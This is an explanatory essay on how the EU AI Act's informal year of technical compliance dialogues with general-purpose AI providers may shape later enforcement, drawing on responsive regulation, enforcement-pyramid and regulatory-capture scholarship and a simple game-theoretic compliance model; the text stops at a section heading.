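# How informal dialogue between regulators and AI developers shapes later enforcement

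## What an informal dialogue period is, and what the EU promised AI developers

An informal dialogue period is a time when companies must already follow a law but the regulator cannot yet punish breaches, or has said that it will not. Officials instead meet informally with the companies, ask how they plan to comply and answer their questions.

The clearest case in AI regulation comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of the Act governs general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these providers. From 2 August 2025 to 2 August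 2026, providers had to obey the Act, but the AI Office had no power to fine them. During that year the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with providers about how they meet their duties.

People who study regulation disagree about how such a year affects later enforcement. Some expect the regulator to come to understand its industry and companies to develop a habit of compliance. Others expect the regulator to grow too close to the companies, and the companies to learn to count on leniency.

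### What sets a dialogue period apart

A grace period is an announced suspension of penalties, and it need not involve any dialogue. A tax authority that waives late-filing fines for the first six months of a new return has granted one, even if its officials never meet a taxpayer. The EU's year combined a grace period with dialogue, since the statute held back the penalties and the AI Office held meetings in the meantime. The two could have different effects. Companies that go unpunished may learn that they can ignore the rules with little consequence, whatever the regulator does in the meantime. Through meetings, the regulator may learn how the models work, or its officials may become reluctant to punish people they know. If enforcement is weak after a dialogue period, it still has to be established whether the suspended penalties or the meetings were responsible.

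Consultation on a draft rule comes before any compliance dialogue and addresses what the rule should require of everybody. No firm can be in breach at that stage because no duty exists yet. Before the Commission issued its guidelines on general-purpose AI under the AI Act, it ran a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign and follow to show compliance, took longer. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions. Rival firms, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups all took part. A compliance dialogue, by contrast, concerns one company and its models, and outsiders do not attend. The Signatory Taskforce, which the Code's signatories set up to apply it consistently and the AI Office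 chairs, falls somewhere between discussing a rule and discussing compliance with it.

An informal dialogue period is harder to distinguish from routine supervision, since the meetings may look identical. A firm that refuses to cooperate during the dialogue period loses some goodwill, whereas afterwards the regulator can compel it to answer. In the EU, dialogue has continued since the period ended. In an FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission described technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". It wrote that the AI Office would continue them after 2 August 2026 and, "if anything, intensify" them, turning to its formal powers where dialogue was "not sufficient". WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law-firm note, discusses that preference alongside calls from other European bodies for strong enforcement, and concludes that the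 AI Office's use of its powers is difficult to predict.

A technical compliance dialogue is different from a "structured dialogue", a formal step in the AI Act that the AI Office may take before it demands information, access to a model or corrective measures. A structured dialogue is part of the enforcement procedure and can end in commitments that bind the company. The Act gives technical compliance dialogues no such standing.

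### Supervision, enforcement and capture

Supervision is the continuing work of overseeing firms by reading their reports, examining their practices and telling them what the regulator expects. Enforcement is the use of legal power to make a firm act or to punish it for a breach. Many regulators treat enforcement as part of supervision. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada's *Infographic* divides supervision into promoting good conduct, monitoring it and enforcing obligations, with tools that range from meetings and guidance to notices of violation and court action. Clive Briault, who chairs the Toronto Centre's banking advisory board, similarly calls enforcement "one component of effective supervisory intervention" in a note summarised in Starling Insights' *The Role of Enforcement in Supervision* (2026). Briault places authorities on a spectrum from "persuasion and dialogue" to an "enforcement-driven"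 approach. Most regulators can choose their place on that spectrum and move along it, but the AI Office could not during its first year.

Capture is the systematic steering of a regulator's decisions towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer a model of the public interest that others could disprove, demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. This standard is stricter than common usage, which often applies the word to any regulator that seems soft. A regulator that goes easy on firms because it lacks staff or has made a mistake does not meet the standard, and neither does a regulation that merely happens to suit the industry.

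Carpenter and Moss's favourite cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because with age it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". They point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted this, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that the railroads controlled the commission. They also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but leaves some, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime. In a dialogue period, the realistic worry about the AI Office is weak capture, which is much harder to detect than open collusion between a regulator and its industry.

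### The timetable

General-purpose AI providers' duties under the Act took effect a year before the Commission's powers to investigate and fine them, because Article 113 staggers the dates on which parts of the Act apply. According to the consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but some parts apply from 2 August 2025. The earlier date covers Chapter V, which contains the providers' duties, and the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101 on fines for these providers. Article 101 and the section on the Commission's investigative powers apply from the general date in 2026.

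Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content, though providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

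The AI Office had a little formal authority during the year. From August 2025 the Commission could already decide whether a model counted as a systemic-risk model, even if the provider objected. It also expected any company that was training such a model for release after 2 August 2025, or planning to, to notify it within two weeks of that date. But it could not act against a company that failed to do so.

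Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take the steps needed to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, an online copy of the relevant provision. This postpones the compliance deadline itself, not just the penalty for missing it. When the AI Office gained its powers, the provider of a model released in July 2025 therefore still had a year to comply, while the provider of one released in September 2025 had no time left. Developers replace their leading models often, so the older models matter less each month, but they complicate any count of who was in breach during the dialogue year.

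The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for a large group of high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not change the date when enforcement against general-purpose AI providers starts.

### The powers that arrived in August 2026

The AI Office can now use four powers under the Act. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the first three as designed to escalate in sequence, with the power to fine backing all three.

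The mildest power is the request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. That warning is the main practical difference from the questions asked during the dialogue year. Providers already had to hand over documentation on request then, but the AI Office had no legal power to act against a company that answered vaguely.

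Under *Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information from the company is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, allows this access to include the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), these rules entered into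 force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power they regulate took effect.

The next stage is corrective measures. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has exposed or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before any of these measures, and at this stage the dialogue can produce a settlement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph likens this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies without a finding that they broke the law. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before completing the full sequence,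 based on an apparent breach, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

Finally, *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The same cap applies whether a provider breaches its substantive duties, gives a misleading answer to a request for information, refuses access or fails to carry out a corrective measure. In each case, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel,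 reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are strong on paper but slow to use, since a case that goes through every stage requires documents, testing, legal drafting and probably litigation. That gives the AI Office a practical reason to prefer dialogue even now, apart from any sympathy for the companies.

### What the Commission offered for the first year

On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, the European Commission explained in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) how it would treat providers in the meantime. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission said it would base its enforcement on them, so companies had good reason to read them as a statement of intent.

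The Commission's central promise was that the AI Office would take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", but it did not define the three adjectives. "Staged" fits both the order of the powers in the Act and the enforcement pyramid of regulatory theory, which ranks measures from frequent persuasion to rare sanctions. The AI Office also encouraged "close informal cooperation" while a model was still in training, especially for models with systemic risk, both to make compliance easier and to get models onto the market on time. Early contact lets officials see a model before release, when it is easiest to change, but it also gives them a stake in the company's launch schedule.

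The Commission invited providers who foresaw difficulties to tell it how and when they would comply. It promised "particular consideration" to companies that had never placed a model with systemic risk on the market. It also planned to take into account that outside evaluators of AI models were still few and that their methods might be inconsistent at first. These allowances are reasonable for an immature field, but they are open-ended, since the Commission gave no date on which it would consider evaluators' methods settled.

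The guidelines distinguish most sharply between companies that sign the Code of Practice and companies that do not. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary and does not create a legal presumption that the company complies; only formal technical standards, once they exist, can do that. But the Commission said that for companies that follow the Code, it would focus on monitoring whether they keep to it, and that they would enjoy "increased trust".

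Companies that do not sign the Code must prove compliance another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's point by point. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission said this was because the AI Office would know less about how these companies work, which implies that the extra scrutiny is not a punishment for staying out. A sceptic could answer that the scrutiny feels the same to companies whatever the motive, and that signatories gain trust by signing, before there is any evidence of how they perform.

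The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Shortly before the EU's new enforcement powers took effect, Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* noted that Meta did not sign. The split is useful for judging the arrangement later, because some large companies signed and others did not.

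Signing could also help a company facing a fine. The Commission wrote in the guidelines that it "may" treat commitments carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Under the firmer wording of Article 101, the Commission "shall" take into account commitments made in codes of practice. Together, the texts require the Commission to consider a company's commitments but let it decide how far, if at all, they reduce the fine. In separate question-and-answer pages, the Commission went further and promised to presume good faith where signatories had not yet carried out every commitment. The exact wording and legal force of that promise need separate treatment.

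The European Commission qualified these offers by writing that the duties applied from 2 August 2025 even though it would not yet enforce them, and that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce all of them with fines. So providers heard both that the law already bound them and that for a year they would face no consequences for falling short if they were trying to comply. How they weighed these messages depends on what they expected the AI Office to do once it could act.

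### Four points of dispute

Whether a dialogue period helps or harms later enforcement is too broad a question to test. It depends on four narrower disputes, and a regulator could do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might learn a lot from companies but still hesitate to fine them.

- Does closeness make a regulator lenient? If it does, officials who work closely with a company should judge it more gently than officials who see the same facts from a distance. Bank supervision offers a chance to compare the two, because supervisors there have long worked alongside the banks they examine.
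- Who ends up with the expertise? A regulator has gained from the dialogue if, at the end of it, its own staff can check a company's technical claims. If they still need the company's engineers to tell them what the evidence means, the knowledge has stayed where it was. Aircraft certification shows how far this can go, since regulators there have practised delegation, which lets a manufacturer's own staff carry out inspections or approvals on the regulator's behalf.
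- Does early tolerance last? If it ends on schedule, breaches that once drew only advice should begin to draw orders and fines. If they do not, companies may form an expectation of leniency, a belief based on the regulator's past conduct that breaches will go unpunished. Europe's data protection authorities began enforcing a new law in 2018 and have built up a record long enough to examine.
- Do assurances bind in law? Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, courts can hold a public body to a clear assurance it has given. A company facing a fine might argue that the regulator had told it, in a guideline or a meeting, that its conduct would be tolerated. The outcome would turn on how specific the assurance was, who gave it, and whether it covered only the dialogue year or the breaches that continued after it.

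## The case for cooperating before punishing

Regulators were arguing about whether to persuade or punish companies long before anyone regulated AI. Some held that companies obey the law only when they face tough sanctions, and others that gentle persuasion is enough. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) called the dispute "barren" and asked instead when a regulator should persuade and when it should punish. Under their approach, responsive regulation, the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to punishment only when persuasion fails. This is the best-known argument for something like a dialogue period, but it requires that the company expect punishment if it does not cooperate. The EU's year of dialogue met that condition only in part.

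John Braithwaite and John Scholz both concluded that a regulator should cooperate first, retaliate against companies that cheat and forgive those that reform, but they started from different views of what motivates companies. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had spent years watching inspectors at work in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and concluded that many managers want to obey the law for its own sake. Scholz, an American political scientist, assumed that companies care only about money and modelled enforcement as a repeated game. Ayres and Braithwaite trust the policy largely because it does not depend on which view is correct.

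### Why start with persuasion

A company usually knows far more about its own risks than an inspector can discover alone, and written rules do not close the gap. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) quotes Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's argument in *Going by the Book* (1982) that an inspector who walks through a factory enforcing every regulation may miss more serious dangers that the rules don't cover. Fast-changing technology makes this problem worse because detailed rules cannot keep up, and Ayres and Braithwaite give this as a reason to rely heavily on persuasion.

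Officials therefore need people inside the company to talk to them. Braithwaite saw managers in mines and nursing homes take an inspector aside to say that head office had refused to pay for a safety improvement, but would find the money if the inspector insisted. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff gave inspectors a useful tip at almost every inspection, but inspectors who arrived looking like tough law enforcers learned little.

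Punishment can also make a whole industry more resistant to regulation. Bardach and Kagan describe a business culture of resistance, in which companies share methods of fighting the regulator in court and teach them to newcomers. Companies look for loopholes, officials write narrower rules to close them, and both sides lose sight of the risks. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that managers who see themselves as responsible people resent officials who treat them as cheats, and stop regulating themselves. They quote a review of more than fifty studies in which rewards, deadlines or surveillance weakened people's later motivation. Much of the research they draw on involved children and students, so it is weak evidence about how a board of directors reacts to a fine. The fieldwork is more relevant, although it cannot show how common each motive is.

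Persuasion is also cheaper than punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. Scholz gives a hypothetical example in which an agency spends $1,000 policing an evasive firm and secures social benefits worth $9,800, a net gain of $8,800. With a cooperative firm, it spends $300 and secures $9,400, a net gain of $9,100. Cooperation therefore raises the net gain by $300 and leaves the agency $700 more to spend on firms that do not cooperate.

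The company can also gain if the regulator accepts a cheaper way to achieve the same result. Scholz describes a Californian manufacturer that saved millions of dollars by convincing the local air pollution agency to let it switch to a thicker oil. The switch was expected to cut emissions more than the scrubber that the rules required.

Cooperating first depends on the regulator having a credible sanction in reserve. Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War, estimated that about 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and about 5% would try to evade it. The remaining 75% would probably comply, but only if they believed the regulator would punish the 5%. These figures are an administrator's rule of thumb, but the reasoning is plausible. A company willing to pay for compliance may stop if its rivals avoid the expense and go unpunished.

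Even people's willingness to share information depends partly on fear of punishment. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, staff talk to friendly inspectors partly because they think it is right and partly because they expect the regulator to spare those who help. The second reason disappears if the regulator never punishes anybody. A dialogue period may therefore produce less candour than Braithwaite saw in the nursing homes, unless companies already have the later sanctions in mind.

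Ayres and Braithwaite call a regulator that speaks softly while holding great powers a "benign big gun". The label comes from a study of 96 Australian agencies. One group, which included the central bank and the regulators of broadcasting and medicines, could close a business or keep a product off the market but almost never did. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the study did not establish that these agencies achieved more than others.

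Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that a reputation for strength is easy to damage. In 1987 the chairman of Australia's broadcasting regulator complained that gaps in the law had made it a "toothless tiger", and newspapers put the phrase in their headlines. Ayres and Braithwaite wonder whether broadcasters then took the agency less seriously even where its powers were intact. Some regulators with weak powers rely on bluffing, but the AI Office could do little of that in its first year because anyone could read in the AI Act which powers it lacked and when it would receive them.

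### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite propose an enforcement pyramid, with frequent persuasion at the base and rare, severe sanctions at the top. In their example, the regulator first tries to persuade the company. If that fails, it escalates in order through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary plant shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent revocation of the licence. The measures vary by industry, so a bank regulator would need a different list.

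The regulator starts by seeking cooperation, even from companies it distrusts, because it cannot reliably predict which ones will respond. If a company refuses to cooperate, the regulator escalates, but only as far as it must to secure compliance. If the company then reforms, the regulator reduces the pressure and treats it as cooperative again. Otherwise, a company that had broken the rules would have little to gain from reforming.

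The pyramid needs many layers because a regulator with a single drastic sanction can rarely use it. If a regulator can only punish a television station by taking it off the air, politicians and the public will not accept that penalty for ordinary offences, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a regulator that faces five offences of rising seriousness but has only two penalties, which suit the third and fourth. It must overreact to the two minor offences or ignore them, and it cannot respond adequately to the worst. With more layers, it can make a believable threat in every case. They argue that the pyramid's height also matters, because a severe final sanction encourages companies to settle near the base even if the regulator never uses it.

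Christine Parker, who tested the theory on Australian businesses with Vibeke Nielsen in 2009, explains in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021) why escalation might work on different kinds of company. For a company that calculates its interests, the prospect of the regulator moving up the pyramid makes early cooperation the better choice. For a company that feels a duty to obey, the regulator's initial patience makes later punishment look legitimate, so the punishment does less damage to that sense of duty. The point about legitimacy favours a dialogue period even if companies don't calculate, because a company that has had a year of advice can less easily complain that a fine is unfair.

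With the powers it gained in August 2026, the AI Office has something like a full pyramid, but during the dialogue year it had little more than the base. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss the difficulty of having only the base in their response to a 1985 model by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin. In the model, a rational company delays complying even with rules worth obeying, because negotiation postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that regulators must escalate when companies delay, with heavier penalties and more frequent inspections. They also predict that persuasion and self-regulation will both work less well for a regulator without the upper layers.

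Responsive regulation therefore seems to count against a year without sanctions. It supports the EU's arrangement only if companies behaved in 2025 as though regulators already had their 2026 enforcement powers. Whether that would have been rational depends on how much weight companies gave to future consequences.

### How a later penalty can secure compliance now

Scholz treats enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side gains in the short run by exploiting the other, but both lose if both try it. He builds an example from two Californian pollution cases, with some of the figures estimated and others hypothetical:

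- If both sides cooperate, the company spends $2 million and removes 100 tons of pollution.
- If the company cheats a trusting regulator, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons.
- If the two sides fight, the company spends $3 million and removes 75 tons.
- If the company cooperates and the regulator still insists on every rule, the company spends $4 million and removes 125 tons.

In a single encounter, the company does better by cheating and the regulator does better by being strict, whatever the other does. They therefore end up in conflict, although cooperation would have been cheaper for the company and better for the public.

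Repeated encounters between a regulator and a company make cooperation possible. Scholz recommends "tit for tat", in which the regulator cooperates at first and then copies the company's previous move. The strategy had done well in computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, because a player using it never cheats first, retaliates at once and forgives quickly. A company facing such a regulator must weigh the gains from cheating now against the losses later.

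A company's discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to the next period. It reflects the cost of waiting for money and the chance that there will be a next period. In his pollution example, Scholz calculates that complying is the company's best strategy if δ is above 0.5. He estimates that δ for a typical corporation is 0.8 a year, based on a cost of capital of about 20%.

Scholz's regulator can retaliate in the next round, whereas in a dialogue period the company has a head start. The following numbers are an illustration and do not estimate any AI company's real position. Each month the company receives:

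- 5 if it evades and the regulator is lenient (T)
- 3 if both cooperate (R)
- 1 if both are hostile (P)

The regulator cannot retaliate for k months, after which it is hostile to an evader permanently. A company that complies from the start receives 3 every month. One that evades receives 5 for k months and 1 in every month after that. In today's value, the two streams are worth:

Complying: R / (1 − δ)

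Evading: [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as evading when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The left side is the weight the company gives today to the month in which penalties begin. If penalties are twelve months away and δ is 0.95 a month, the weight is 0.54 and the company complies. If δ is 0.90, the weight falls to 0.28 and the company evades. A more patient company, with δ at 0.95, would comply throughout a dialogue period of up to 13 months, but one with δ at 0.90 would do so only if the period lasted six months or less.

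The table adds a case in which the regulator forgives everything at the deadline.

| Total value to the company today | δ = 0.95 a month | δ = 0.90 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Comply from the start | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Evade for 12 months, then face permanent hostility | 56.8 | 38.7 |
| Evade for 12 months, then comply with all forgiven | 78.4 | 44.4 |

If the regulator forgives past evasion at the deadline, the patient company no longer gains by complying early. It does better by waiting, because it receives 5 a month for a year and 3 a month afterwards, rather than 3 a month throughout. This holds for every value of δ, however far-sighted the company is. Early compliance is rational in this game only if the regulator treats companies worse after the deadline for having evaded before it.

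Permanent hostility is a poor solution, however. Scholz points out that offenders would have no reason to reform if a regulator blacklisted them permanently. Ordinary tit for tat is too lenient here, since it would answer twelve months of evasion with a single month of hostility.

An intermediate punishment could work, but it would have to be substantial. At δ = 0.95, the regulator would need to stay hostile for 38 months before restoring cooperation. Alternatively, it could impose a single fine of just over 34 at the deadline, compared with the extra 24 the company gained by evading. The fine has to exceed the gain because the company pays it later.

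The monthly discount factors in the illustration describe very impatient companies. Scholz's 0.8 a year is about 0.98 a month, so the cost of capital alone would not lead a typical corporation to evade for a year if it were certain that permanent retaliation would follow. Doubt about the future is a more likely reason to evade. A start-up may not expect to survive, and a large company may suspect that the regulator will never use its powers. If evaders that escape retaliation keep collecting 5 a month, a company with Scholz's discount factor will comply only when it thinks retaliation is at least 62.5% likely. Companies in the EU had some reason for such doubts, because legislators postponed another part of the AI Act shortly before it was due to apply.

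Without fining a company for early evasion, a regulator can still inspect it more often, give it less benefit of the doubt, or move faster to formal measures if the breach continues. The Commission's guidelines, however, tied favourable treatment mainly to signing the Code of Practice and only partly to conduct during the year. A company that signed and then did little would therefore have faced a weaker threat of punishment than the game requires.

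The regulator must also find out who evaded. According to Scholz, uncertainty about a company's conduct has the same effect as a longer wait. If detection takes two years instead of one, the weight on the penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Meetings can shorten the wait, because a company that describes its practices leaves a record. But a company has a reason to say less if it expects officials to use that record against it. A regulator that wants companies to speak candidly, and also to comply early because it will remember what they did, has to tell them in advance which admissions it will treat leniently.

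### What happened when regulators tried it

Jeroen van der Heijden, a scholar of regulation, searched more than 1,000 journal articles that cite *Responsive Regulation* and found 30 that directly assessed how responsive regulation performed. They covered 24 cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference, or the outcome depended on how officials applied it, how companies experienced it or what other reforms were under way. He summarises the results in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, and published the full review as *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020).

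This is weak evidence for a general claim in either direction. The successes include higher tax revenue in Florida and greater energy savings by Chinese firms, but half of the favourable cases had no figures. Many studies took place within five years of the change, perhaps too soon to see its full effect. Van der Heijden himself concludes that "it depends", and we can learn little about any one regulator by comparing totals across such different cases.

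The conditions that recur in the review are more useful, and several match those in the game. The strategy tends to work better when regulator and company meet repeatedly, when companies have long time horizons, and when the industry knows that the regulator will follow through. A reputation for softness is likely to weaken compliance across an industry. Van der Heijden also reports that a penalty at the very start can have symbolic value by showing that the regulator is serious, but the EU's timetable ruled out such a penalty.

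Researchers have also found that companies often think the regulator is harsher than it means to be, and that the ones that know the rules least may see escalation as bullying. Officials may then punish a company that already distrusts them, make it more distrustful, and escalate again. Van der Heijden calls this a "vicious circle of antagonism," a phrase from a 2009 study of the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority by Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk. Officials can lower this risk by explaining their strategy at the outset. A dialogue period is a natural time to do so, provided they say what would make them escalate as well as how they would like to cooperate.

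Officials also find the middle of the pyramid hard to use. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that gradual escalation has proved difficult in many respects and that the pyramid's popularity has little to do with its results. Mascini suggests that practitioners liked it because it gave a theoretical justification for the professional freedom they already wanted. If so, a regulator's enthusiasm for responsive regulation is weak evidence that it will ever move beyond persuasion.

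### Baldwin and Black's objections

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) is the most systematic criticism of the pyramid. It draws partly on fifty interviews with staff of the British environment and food ministry. Baldwin and Black, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, accept that the pyramid was a considerable advance on relying wholly on persuasion or wholly on punishment, but they doubt that it suits as many situations as its popularity implies.

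Critics argue that where a failure could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper layers of the enforcement pyramid. Defenders answer that persuasion should still come first where possible, because companies are more willing to comply with a regulator they think is fair. That answer is reasonable for tax collection, but much less so for harm that cannot be undone. A better reply is to allow exceptions, and Braithwaite, on his website, describes starting at the bottom of the pyramid as a presumption. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases is one such exception, but it was not yet available during the dialogue year, when the Commission had only persuasion to stop a provider from releasing a dangerous model.

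Baldwin and Black also think it wasteful to begin at the base of the pyramid with companies that will not respond. Braithwaite later revised the theory to address this. He argued that regulators should still open with negotiation, but then continue it with well-intentioned companies, deter calculating ones, and take away the licences of those too incompetent or irrational to respond to either. The revised theory is more realistic but harder to apply, because the regulator has to know which kind of company it is facing. A new regulator does not know this, and a period of dialogue is one way to find out, though an imperfect one, since Ayres and Braithwaite themselves say that executives tend to show their most responsible side when they meet officials.

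Another objection is that competition often influences companies far more than any regulator does. In the illustration, competition raises the reward for evasion. If evading is worth 7 a month instead of 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the company with δ at 0.95 no longer complies during a twelve-month wait. A company patient enough to comply in a less competitive industry may not comply in one where a few months' lead is valuable. Under the theory, the remedy is a larger or more certain penalty, which an informal meeting cannot provide.

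According to Baldwin and Black, regulators in some industries deal with the same company too rarely for escalation to work. This is less of a problem for the AI Office, which oversees a few large developers that often release new models. Bardach and Kagan's figures, cited by Scholz, show how unusual this is. The American workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy inspectorate, known as more cooperative, had one for every 63. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, those that oversaw fewer companies and kept the same inspectors in regular contact with them were also more likely to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that these conditions also make capture easier.

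Several regulators may also oversee the same company and send it conflicting signals. Even a regulator acting alone may fail to escalate because it lacks evidence, money or political support, or because its sanctions are too small to matter or too drastic to use. Ayres and Braithwaite foresaw the problem with drastic sanctions and therefore proposed many layers of enforcement, but these do not help a regulator whose political superiors oppose escalation. Ordering the withdrawal of a model on which thousands of businesses rely would be extremely disruptive, so the AI Office's credibility is likely to rest on information requests, evaluations and moderate fines.

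Braithwaite's revisions do least to answer the objection that responsive regulation is unfair. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who argues that a responsive regulator punishes companies for being uncooperative when it should look at how much harm they did. A company that causes widespread harm and then cooperates may get a light penalty, while another is punished heavily for a minor breach because it argued. Published guidelines can limit such disparities but make the regulator somewhat less flexible. Ayres and Braithwaite would also include public interest groups in the negotiations, so that a third party can object to a lenient deal. The AI Office's technical compliance dialogues had no such third party. If the Office had given two providers with equally weak safety testing different terms that year because one was easier to deal with, outsiders would have had little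 chance of finding out.

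## The case that early dialogue weakens later enforcement

Responsive regulation works only if companies expect punishment when persuasion fails. Critics of early dialogue think it can destroy this expectation or leave officials less willing to punish. They offer several explanations, which call for different remedies. An industry may use its political influence to sway the regulator. Officials may adopt the industry's outlook without noticing. Companies may supply so much material that they set the regulator's agenda. Or companies may see that nobody gets punished, which can happen even if they never meet officials.

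### Organised industries and ageing regulators

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

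Stigler argued that companies have more reason to organise than the public does. A lenient decision may be worth millions to each of a handful of companies, while costing each member of the public too little to notice. The companies therefore follow the regulator's work closely, and because there are few of them, they can easily agree to act together. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the university's Stigler Center, lists their options as lobbying, financing campaigns and offering jobs to politicians who leave office. Mahoney (2025), in *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, argues that in the United States jobs after government have become a more important way for industries to pay for favourable treatment.

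Companies have the greatest advantage once a law has passed and officials must settle the details. During the US debate over financial reform in 2009 and 2010, a coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations campaigned for stricter rules. The work then moved to the agencies, and early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the derivatives regulator, estimated that probably more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months were with large institutions or corporations. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives this as an example of how broad campaigns lack the staff to keep visiting regulators month after month. The AI Office's compliance dialogues are even more one-sided, because outsiders do not attend them. But Stigler's theory gives no reason to think that industries would lobby less if there were no dialogue.

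The American political scientist Marver Bernstein, partly inspired by Richard Olney's 1892 prediction about the railroad commission, added a theory of how regulators change with age in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In Meier and Plumlee's summary (*Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, 1978), agencies become rigid as they grow older, lose general political support and fall under the industry's control. The loss of support is the important step, because the public that demanded the law turns to other matters and only the companies keep paying attention.

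The evidence for this life cycle is mixed at best. Weingast (1978) compared the budgets of several American agencies with rival theories' predictions of how Congress would fund them. The budgets showed the influence of groups other than the regulated producers, which counted against Bernstein's theory, though Weingast called the results tentative. The theory also explains little about what happens within a single year, and the AI Office was new when its dialogues began. It does suggest that waiting is risky, because the AI Office could not impose its first fine until two years after the AI Act entered into force, and some of the political support for the law may have faded by then.

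### Officials who come to think like the industry

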